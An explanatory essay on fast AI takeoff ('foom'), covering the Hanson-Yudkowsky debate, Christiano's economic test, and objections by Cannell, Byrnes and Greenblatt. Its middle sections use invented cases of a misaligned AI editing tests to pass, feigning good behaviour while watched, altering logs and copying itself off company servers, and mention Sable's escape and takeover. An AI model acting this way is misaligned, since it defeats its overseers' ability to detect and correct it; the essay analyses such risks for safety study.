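# Fast AI takeoff ("foom") and what an early catastrophic failure would look like

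## What a fast takeoff is, and two meanings of a contained failure

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some writers on AI risk expect takeoff to last days or months and to happen inside a single project, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Others expect years of growing AI use across the economy before any system far exceeds human ability. The disagreement matters for safety because the type of takeoff would affect where the first serious failure happens and how long people have to respond.

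The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens its collection of definitions with this passage.

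An intelligence explosion requires more than one round of improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes one AI creating a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at AI research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, but people apply the phrase to very different amounts of automation. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, while Ord also counts cases where humans still do almost all of the work. In the broader sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, though the gains could quickly fizzle out. It becomes an intelligence explosion if it drives a rapid and accelerating rise in AI ability. For that to happen, each gain in intelligence has to bring a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher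 David Chalmers made a version of this assumption explicit in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis.

Wiktionary traces "foom" to the sound of a muffled explosion. The word entered the AI literature largely through a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on their blog in late 2008, which included Hanson's post "AI Go Foom". The foreword to the collected edition, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), uses "foom" for AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. The dispute was about more than speed. Yudkowsky had in mind a small team building a single AI that can reprogram itself and soon outgrows the rest of the world, which he called, in a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Foom is therefore a takeoff that lasts days to months and happens inside a single project.

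### Three questions that "fast" runs together

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how long a takeoff would last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts takeoffs by clock time. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* restates his categories, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Takeoff starts when a system is roughly at human level and ends when it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) quotes his definition of this as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", which is a much higher bar than outperforming any one person. Foom, at days to months, overlaps the long end of Bostrom's fast category and the short end of his moderate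 one.

Few people stick to these bands. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI improves gradually "over months or years", which is Bostrom's moderate band. So when a researcher predicts a slow takeoff, readers learn very little unless the researcher also says how long it would take.

A separate question is whether progress would jump. In a continuous takeoff, AI ability follows roughly the path that people would have expected from past progress; in a discontinuous one it leaps ahead of that path. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise and keeps it apart from speed. A little mathematics shows why that is right. Write A for an AI's ability at research. A common model of recursive self-improvement, which Ord examines in detail, makes the rate at which A grows depend on A itself:

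dA/dt = k·Aʳ

When r is 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the infinite series of doublings fits into two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, since something would get in the way first, but the curve could still fit for a while. The curve has no jumps, and an observer who knew the equation could predict every point on it, but extending last year's trend would give a badly wrong forecast. Barnett raises a similar problem with the idea of continuity, pointing out that anyone who extrapolated from the technological progress of the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution.

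The last question is whether takeoff happens in one project or across the world. According to Barnett, Hanson thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months. But he rejects the idea that one project, or even a small set of projects, would get far ahead of everyone else. The transition he describes would therefore be fast without being a foom, though his side of the debate is often taken to be the "slow" one.

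A single project could also get massively ahead without a sudden jump in AI development. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting this to happen, with the project either outspending its rivals or turning a small lead into a large one. A project that got far enough ahead would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all other actors combined.

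The three answers tend to go together. If AI improves very quickly, a rival who is a few months behind is far behind in ability, and Ord counts this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. But the answers don't go together by definition, so even if takeoff is quick, it may not happen in one place.

### Christiano's economic test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different way to distinguish slow from fast takeoff, based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In 2008, Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at roughly 15 years, or a little under 5% growth a year. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes several years of growth at about four times that rate, followed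 by even faster growth.

AI Impacts looked for historical cases that would count as fast on a scaled version of this test, meaning that output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled within a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records there are sparse. The industrial revolution does not meet the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, but not quite unprecedented.

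Barnett points out that the test leaves room for a third view, on which output never doubles in a single year. "Slow" is also an unfortunate label. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could well be the quicker of the two in calendar time, since AI would be contributing to AI development throughout, instead of only near the end.

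The test measures how much AI has already changed the world by the time it becomes dangerous. The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that if takeoff is slow in this sense, AI plays a large part in everyday life well before any system outdoes people. By then, companies depend on AI, governments have had to deal with it, and many people have seen it go wrong. If takeoff is fast, the first vastly superhuman system could appear while the economy still looks fairly ordinary. The test does not show how many projects are close to the lead, though. Christiano's description of slow takeoff allowed for acceleration across the broader economy "or a large firm", so a takeoff could count as slow even with one company well ahead.

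### Misalignment, with an example

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. The company wants code that works, but the assistant can earn the same reward by editing the tests so that they always pass, and training may leave it with the aim of getting passes by whatever means are available. The assistant would then be misaligned even though nobody told it to cheat and no component had broken. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat ordinary malfunctions as a separate route to losing control of AI, and think they might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

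If the company's reviewers catch the assistant editing a test, that is a small warning shot, meaning a visible failure, short of irreversible disaster, that shows people the danger. A more capable assistant might work out that the reviewers are checking everything, leave the tests alone, and start editing them once the checks stop. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its own aims once it expects to succeed. If the assistant also sets up copies of itself on the company's computers, or elsewhere, without authorisation or oversight, those copies are a rogue deployment.

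An early failure is the first serious harmful action by a misaligned AI, before AI runs much of the economy. Stealing passwords to escape from the company's network would be a candidate, while editing a test is too minor to count.

### Confined and contained

If foom is the right picture, an early failure has to start in one project, because nobody else has an AI of that kind. Such a failure is confined, meaning that the AI has not yet spread beyond the project when things go wrong. A contained failure is one that people detect and stop before it spreads. The two are easy to confuse, since a fire "contained" to the kitchen may be one that never left the kitchen or one that the fire brigade put out.

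The scale that Stix and colleagues built for loss-of-control events helps distinguish these two meanings. It grades events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Deviations, the lowest grade, do some harm but are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control, the highest grade, is permanent, as with human extinction. The grade doesn't depend on where an event began, so a failure that starts on one company's servers could fall anywhere on the scale.

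Four invented cases show that one of the two properties can be present without the other. In each case, a misaligned AI copies itself to computers where its developers cannot switch it off.

A laboratory is testing a model that nobody else has. The model starts sending its own files to a rented server. A security engineer notices the traffic, cuts the connection and has the copy deleted within the hour. This failure is confined, and it is also contained because the engineer stopped it.

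In another case, the same laboratory has a model that is better at hacking. Before sending anything, the model alters the logs the engineer relies on. By the time anyone looks, copies are running in a dozen countries and finding new machines faster than people can clear the old ones. Although this failure was as confined at the start as the previous one, nobody contained it.

Suppose instead that takeoff is slow and thousands of companies use assistants built on one model. After a faulty update, the assistants at several hundred companies start copying themselves to outside servers. The companies have seen smaller incidents like this, and they have independent monitoring and a rehearsed way to undo an update. Within two days they remove every copy, before any other company has trouble. This failure is contained in the sense that people stop it, although it was never confined.

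In the final example, the failure is neither confined nor contained. The same assistants schedule freight and run parts of the power grid. Switching them off would interrupt food deliveries, so the companies put off the decision while they argue about who should pay, and the copies keep spreading.

A good outcome depends on people noticing the failure in time and being able to act. The number of places where the failure starts may affect both, but it does not determine either.

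On the fast view, a failure would be confined to one project almost by definition, though people might not be able to stop it. Stopping it may be easier in a single project, which has a limited number of machines and a fairly small group of people who know the system and can turn it off. But the speed that keeps the AI inside one project also leaves less time to notice that anything is wrong. Ord adds that bigger jumps in ability from one model to the next would take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI, so the project's staff might face a serious failure without ever having dealt with a smaller one. In the fast case Bostrom describes, the failure would be over before anyone had tried to contain it: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, 2020).

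## The foom argument of Yudkowsky and Hanson's objections

Bostrom's scenario, in which humanity has lost before anyone notices, requires an AI that improves faster than people can react. Yudkowsky made the main argument for expecting such an AI in his 2008 debate with Hanson, defended it against Hanson in person in 2011, and gave the fullest version in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). People still rely on this argument. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that two prominent warnings from that year, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both rest on the same sequence of an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment.

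### Reinvesting intelligence

The argument starts from compound interest. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares two things an investor can do with the interest from a bond. An investor who puts it in a drawer gets the same sum every year, so the total after t years is y = m·t. An investor who buys more bonds with it also earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially, following dy/dt = m·y.

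Scientists use their brains to produce computers and better theories, which help with further research, but nobody has used these results to make neurons faster or to improve the brain's basic methods of thinking. An AI could make such changes to itself because it is software running on computers. Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the extra thinking ability that a system gains by using its thinking ability to improve itself.

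Yudkowsky treats an AI differently from a firm or an economy. A successful company can hire more people and buy them better tools, but the new people have the same kind of brain as the old ones. Adding people is also a poor substitute for making a single mind more intelligent. *Hard Takeoff* argues that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers can't connect ideas as directly as one scientist who has read them all.

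In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same idea as a relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires.

Suppose a project's researchers supply 10 units of effort a month, and an AI of ability A supplies another A units. When A reaches 10, the AI contributes as much as the researchers do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, and beyond it the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If raising A by one point takes 10 units of effort at the crossover, A is then rising by (10 + 10)/10 = 2 points a month. How long A takes to get from 10 to 90 depends on how the effort needed per point changes as A rises.

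| Cost of one more point of ability | Points gained per month at A = 10 | Points gained per month at A = 90 | Time from 10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with ability (A units) | 2 | 1.1 | 64 months |
| Stays at 10 units | 2 | 10 | 16 months |
| Falls as ability rises (100/A units) | 2 | 90 | 6 months |

All three projects have an AI that helps to improve itself, and at the crossover they are improving at the same rate. But one of them takes more than five years to make the same progress that another makes in six months. So Yudkowsky has to show both that AI will do AI research and that improvement does not become much harder as the AI gets better.

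Yudkowsky's own illustration is a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough for Enrico Fermi to shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The count grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons come out after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

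The size of the return and how soon it arrives therefore both matter. With k below 1, AI research would run into diminishing returns and fizzle out. With k slightly above 1, AI would grow roughly as economies do, though perhaps with much shorter doubling times, which is approximately the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. Foom requires both k well above 1 and a quick return. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could get quick returns by rewriting its own code and by renting or stealing computers, since neither requires waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

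*Hard Takeoff* also argues that a gentle takeoff is unlikely. When a system's output feeds back into its own ability to improve, Yudkowsky expects it either to peter out or to "go FOOM", because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One commenter called this a false dichotomy, since m in the bond equation can take any value and no line separates fast from slow. The objection has merit, because growth can accelerate and still be slow at first, as it would if an AI started with a doubling time of ten years. Another commenter had argued that, without numerical predictions, Yudkowsky could not rule out a takeoff of six months. He answered that human timescales cover a small range, so an AI's takeoff would probably be faster or slower than that. His answer is a reason not to assume a convenient pace, but the claim that takeoff would take days or months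 still depends on the returns being quick.

### What human evolution shows

In 2013, no AI could substantially improve itself, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in how natural selection produced the human brain.

One piece of evidence is the timing of human evolution. By the dates Yudkowsky uses, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took another 1.8 million. If each step up in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

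Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons, and extra thinking were of little further use, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy could go to, say, the immune system. Instead, human ancestors' brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better mental software made extra neurons more worth having, much as people may spend more on lighting once it becomes cheap. He admits that this gives no numerical estimate of the returns.

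The gap between chimpanzees and humans also suggests that fairly small changes in design can make a very large difference to what a mind can do. A few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, and their brains have a similar overall anatomy, yet only humans have been to the Moon. *Hard Takeoff* points out that such a jump in ability needs no self-improvement, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes later based a separate case for foom on this idea.

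Evolution produced all of this slowly and without foresight. A gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Engineers can plan ahead and change many things at once, so Yudkowsky expects the same path to be easier for them than it was for evolution.

The most serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument is that the human leap may have been a one-off. Perhaps humans pulled away from chimpanzees mainly because they learned to talk, which let knowledge build up across people and generations. An AI built by humans would already have access to that knowledge, so it could not get the same gain again. Yudkowsky grants that our ancestors crossed thresholds of this sort, but he doubts that so young a species has already crossed all of them, since no human can copy a skill directly into another person's head or rewrite a badly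 designed part of the brain.

That doubt is reasonable but weaker than the evidence about timing. The fossil record counts against the idea that intelligence gets steeply harder to improve on the way up to the human level, but it contains no evidence about what happens above that level, which is what foom depends on.

### From fast growth to a single winner

Large returns don't guarantee that one project will get far ahead of the others, as the argument requires. In 2013 China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. Australia was richer, but China could grow faster by importing knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans in this way, because no genes passed from one species to the other. Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects will be able to use each other's advances, as countries do, or will be as isolated from each other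 as species are.

Yudkowsky thinks AI projects could be like separate species, unable to share improvements, if the leading projects keep their methods secret or if their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. If the leader then becomes superintelligent while its nearest rival is seven days behind, it can stop that rival from ever catching up. Yudkowsky argues that if the returns to self-improvement are high enough, one project wins almost regardless of anything else.

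Yudkowsky's example of how intelligence would turn into power now looks dated. In it, an AI works out how to predict the structure of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some of them within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved protein structure prediction. It is a specialised program that does not improve itself, and the company published both the method and the code. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who offered proteins as only one possible route. But the advance came without a takeoff and was shared publicly, rather than being made privately by one AI as in his example.

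Yudkowsky conceded that a world of many trading AIs was "not completely unthinkable". Hanson's arguments had persuaded him, as had the fact that chess programs improved faster once their developers began to share code. He still expected a single winner.

### Many small pieces

Hanson accepts that AI could speed up the whole economy, but not that one project would outgrow the rest. He opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work.

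The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to build them. In 1968 the team demonstrated video conferencing, hypertext and an early form of email. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without taking over anything. Hanson concludes that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

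Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools only slightly improved the minds designing them. This is a fair distinction, but an AI that can edit its own code still needs the small insights to find edits that help. Hanson made this point in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), writing that the ability to change oneself need not bring "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

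In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supported the claim about small pieces with research on innovation. He said that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one, and that citations suggest no academic field advances mainly in big lumps. In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, he compared expecting foom to the mistake of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. He thinks intelligence is also a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it.

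This objection affects how fast the AI could improve. If progress comes from thousands of separate discoveries, each with its own difficulties, a single breakthrough will not set off a long chain of others. The objection is weaker if the AI can run many copies of itself and make thousands of these discoveries at a time. Hanson would then ask why only one project has such an AI.

### Trade, copying and earlier growth spurts

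During the debate, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It narrows if firms buy from one another, use common standards, or find out what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. They largely agree about which factors matter, but disagree about whether recursivity would outweigh all the other factors.

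Hanson pointed out in his 2014 review that a project hiding its improvements stops others from building on them, but has to grow without the money it could have made by selling them. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, it does so for the project's rivals too. To take over the world, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson could not see where so large an advantage would come from.

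Hanson also appeals to history. He thinks the arrival of humans, farming and industry each greatly raised the growth rate of the human world, and he expects another such transition, probably caused by AI. In Hanson (2023), *AI risk, again*, he argues that in the earlier transitions large parts of the world "exploded together", without one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest. He predicts that the next transition will last about a decade, which would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal a misaligned AI.

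The historical argument is weaker than the one about trade. In the forum discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one commenter replied that each transition did begin with a small group: perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa, up to a million in Mesopotamia, and a few million in Britain. Other ways of life then mostly disappeared. Another commenter pointed out that three data points are too few to infer much about a fourth. The reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* notes that the decade figure comes from extrapolating a table of past growth rates.

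This dispute reflects a disagreement about method. Hanson trusts measured patterns and is wary of new theories about situations nobody has seen. Yudkowsky thinks such patterns hold only while their causes stay the same. For example, computer chips improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them. A mind running a million times faster than a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to take the usual 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. It might still have to wait for factories and experiments, so his argument relies more on software.

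### Is foom still the main reason to worry?

When Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, concern about AI had become a small industry, but he found almost no recent work on whether foom was likely. He argued that without foom, society could treat a misbehaving AI much as it treats a misbehaving company. Companies are more powerful than most individuals, but law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. A developer that lost control of its AI would suffer much of the harm itself, so it would have good reason to be careful. He thought only foom, or a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, justified large public efforts so early.

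In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson puts the probability of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent", because it needs an advance that is sudden, improves a very broad range of abilities, and stays secret inside one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and he expects the combination to be rarer still. The AI's owners would also have to miss a radical change in its aims, even though the AI is profitable and they test it heavily.

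Some of Hanson's other forecasts look less plausible now. In the 2019 interview, he said human-level AI was at least a century away and expected the first such systems to be computer copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and that Christiano has replaced him as the main defender of gradual progress. But Hanson's arguments about trade and copying don't depend on brain copies, since they apply to any technology that competitors can buy or imitate.

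The comparison with companies is harder to defend. Courts can punish a company because its managers are people who live under the law and no company is stronger than all the others combined. An AI might become dangerous well short of foom if many organisations relied on it and nobody could safely switch it off. So a low probability of foom removes only one of the reasons for concern about misaligned AI.

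### How much room is there to improve?

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics chips and machine learning, also objected in 2023 that even an AI with no competitors could take off within days only if it could find very large improvements in that time. He thinks it would need to multiply its effective computing power many times over, using more chips, more efficient chips or better software, and he doubts that any of these could increase it enough.

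Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replied that the brain carries out roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on about 10 watts. Cutting the energy per operation by a factor of a million would bring it to around one electronvolt, which is too little for a conventional computer to work reliably. He thinks the brain is already close to the best available trade-off between energy, size and speed.

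In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined a slow-moving AI that breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this made its research only ten times faster, changes that would have taken fifty years would take five. Cannell objected that training a modern AI already requires one of the world's largest supercomputers, so nothing 10,000 times larger exists for it to steal.

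Cannell estimated that training an AI of human ability might take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and the next level up perhaps ten times as many. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million top-end AI chips, which could together perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. If human-level AI needs 10²⁶ operations, an AI that seized all those chips could not quite train the next level in a week. If it needs only 10²⁴, Cannell thought the AI might manage three levels. His case against a very fast takeoff therefore depends on a number he knew only to within a factor of 100, and the stock of chips has grown a great deal since.

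Evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several distant lineages, and human researchers have since arrived at neural networks that resemble them. Cannell takes this as a sign that there is no vastly better software design for an AI to find. He regards the human takeoff as a one-time result of language and culture.

Several readers replied that this argument proves too much. If brains were already efficient and intelligence rises smoothly with computing power, it is hard to see how humans left other animals so far behind. One asked about Einstein, who was far more productive than an average scientist without having a much larger brain. Others doubted that language had used up the gains from sharing knowledge, because most of a great scientist's skill is lost at death, whereas an AI could copy all of its skill to another machine.

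The point about energy is also weaker than it first appears. The brain had to run on the power of a dim light bulb, but a company can build a data centre that uses millions of times as much, so an AI could be much less efficient than a brain and still much more capable.

Cannell's argument is strongest against a takeoff of hours or days. One reader who agreed with much of it still expected AI and human researchers together to improve AI about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months, with each generation taking a few months, before the need for new hardware slowed them down. That pace is at or just beyond the slow end of foom. The replies to Cannell suggest that a takeoff over months is much easier to defend than one over days. Formal models of the feedback loop have since tried to estimate its speed.

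### What the argument implies about failure

If foom happens as Yudkowsky describes and the AI is misaligned, the first serious failure starts in one project, comes with little or no warning, and leaves people no second chance to get the AI's aims right. These conclusions rest on different premises, so one can accept some and reject others.

The claim that the failure starts in one project depends on returns large enough to turn a short lead into a decisive one, and on improvements not reaching rivals first. Hanson's points about trade and copying are strongest here. Cannell's also matter, because a takeoff that lasts a year gives competitors a year to catch up.

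How much warning people get depends on how quickly the returns arrive and on what the AI does before takeoff. Yudkowsky writes that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years" or "days or seconds", and that he is "greatly uncertain" what signs of competence the AI would give in the meantime. He expects the real foom to begin once an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* noticed that people might have years to watch AI approach that level, so they would know something was coming even if the last stage was too fast to follow. There would be no warning at all only if AI reached the threshold in a sudden jump or hid how capable it was.

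The claim that there is only one chance needs the most support. It depends on three assumptions. First, the AI must become too powerful for anyone to correct. Second, it must try to keep its existing aims. Yudkowsky argues that it would, because an AI that aims to make paperclips can predict that changing this aim would lead to fewer paperclips. It would seek energy and materials for the same reason, whether or not it was hostile to people. Third, aims that are nearly right must not be good enough. Yudkowsky compares this to dialing a telephone number, where getting nine-tenths of the digits right does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the intended person. If human values are like that, developers have to succeed on their first attempt, before they have seen how a superintelligent AI behaves.

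A takeoff shared by many projects would relax some of these conditions, because no single AI's aims would determine the whole outcome. Yudkowsky reckons that even one well-designed AI among a million cooperating ones might secure a millionth of the universe for things people value, which he considers a great deal. But he doesn't think a shared takeoff would make people safe by default. AIs could pass improvements to one another but not to human brains, so all of them might leave people behind. Somebody would still have to work out how to give an AI the right aims before that happened.

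## Two recent accounts of a sudden escape from one project

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument relied on an AI that keeps making itself smarter, but two accounts from 2025 describe a sudden loss of control without this. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now studies the brain to make future AI safe, argued that a small group could reach superintelligence soon after discovering a much better learning method. Later that year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It includes the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developers and takes over the world before it learns how to redesign itself.

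### A learning method nobody has found yet

Large language models (LLMs) are the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, working on the same principles as the brain, eventually will.

Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million copies of one basic unit, all running more or less the same learning procedure. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes points to how little human brains differ from chimpanzee brains, and he adds that the same human design later coped with farming, computers and rockets without further changes. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that neuroscientists have not yet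 worked out.

Byrnes guesses that researchers could use this method to train an AI with human ability and speed on something like one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². Cannell's estimates for human-level AI started at 10²⁴, which is fifty times higher. A commenter on Byrnes's post put the brain's computation over a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000.

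Training on a single gaming chip might take many months, so Byrnes expects real projects to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At the chip speed Cannell assumed, ten chips would perform 2 × 10²² operations in a little over three weeks, so Byrnes's numbers are roughly consistent. They could still be wrong, and he does not defend the one-GPU figure in the post. That figure depends on his views about what the brain computes, which many neuroscientists would dispute.

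Byrnes's most unusual guess is that reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, counted from when the new method first does something impressive enough for people to see it as a path to human-level AI. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, "AI 2027" forecasts millions of person-years for the same step.

He expects so little work because the two kinds of AI learn differently. An LLM begins by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. This quickly gives it much of what people know, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps the LLM from going beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against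 itself. Most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled human player, and going far beyond that took little more. A brain-like AI would likewise look unimpressive for most of its development, which would be nearly finished by the time the AI could do useful intellectual work.

### Why takeoff would be sharp without self-improvement

Byrnes explains the speed using Bostrom's relation between research effort and the difficulty of each improvement. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think each advance will be hard, but that AIs will supply enough research effort to speed up progress anyway. Byrnes expects the effort to stay about the same while the advances become easy. In the earlier example, a project's researchers supplied 10 units of effort a month. If each point of ability took 1 unit of effort, they could raise an AI's ability from 10 to 90 in eight months with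 no help from the AI.

The AI could still help towards the end, which would shorten the process further. But Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized this. Byrnes argues that an AI that is excellent at AI research would also be excellent at nearly everything else, so the dangerous change would already have happened.

Byrnes estimates that the whole step would take between zero and two years. Zero means that one training run could take the AI past both thresholds, from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent within the same week. The upper end of his range is slower than foom.

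He also expects that nobody outside the project will have used the AI before it becomes superintelligent, and that even its developers may hardly have used it. Until shortly before that point, LLMs would do almost any job better. A project with ten chips would not need revenue to pay for data centres, as companies that train LLMs do. An engineer could spend a month making the AI much more capable instead of turning the current version into a product. The developers might also have safety or ethical worries, or just want time to study what they had made. So Byrnes mainly expects superintelligence to get onto the internet in a world otherwise much like today's.

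Some people hope that releasing weaker AIs gradually would make this less dangerous, because they would use up the opportunities a superintelligence could exploit, for instance by taking the profitable trades and securing the vulnerable computers. Byrnes replies that a much smarter AI would find opportunities the weaker ones had missed. Even if ability rose in three or five steps, he thinks at least one step would be large enough to give a single AI a decisive strategic advantage.

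Byrnes's case for a single winner is weaker than his case for speed. He says the researchers he worries about publish their papers and code openly, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it is known. Hanson's question about copying therefore applies here too. One project would get far ahead only if it finished before others understood what it had found, or if a lead of a few weeks were enough. Byrnes believes such a lead might be enough, because the first AI to seize some chips would be better placed to seize more.

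### Objections from readers, and Byrnes's replies

The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He agreed that AI has plenty of room to exceed human ability, but doubted that a simple core would make the final stage quick. LLMs also have a simple core, and he thought much of it could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet getting from the basic idea to today's models took many years of research.

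Greenblatt also expected a new method to work badly before it worked well. The first useful version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, so it would appear in a large data centre, not a basement. He expected somebody to use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could make the change even more gradual by combining the new method with imitation of human writing.

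Money is already going into the search for such methods at this scale, which supports Greenblatt's picture. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on why making models bigger is no longer enough: "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

Greenblatt also questioned the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. AlphaZero was much quicker, but he estimated that it still needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player. Someone with ten chips could not easily get 300 times as many.

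Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's learning method must consist of parts that each helped on their own. If there are, say, twenty such parts, researchers might discover a few and get a weak or very expensive human-level AI, then spend years looking for the rest.

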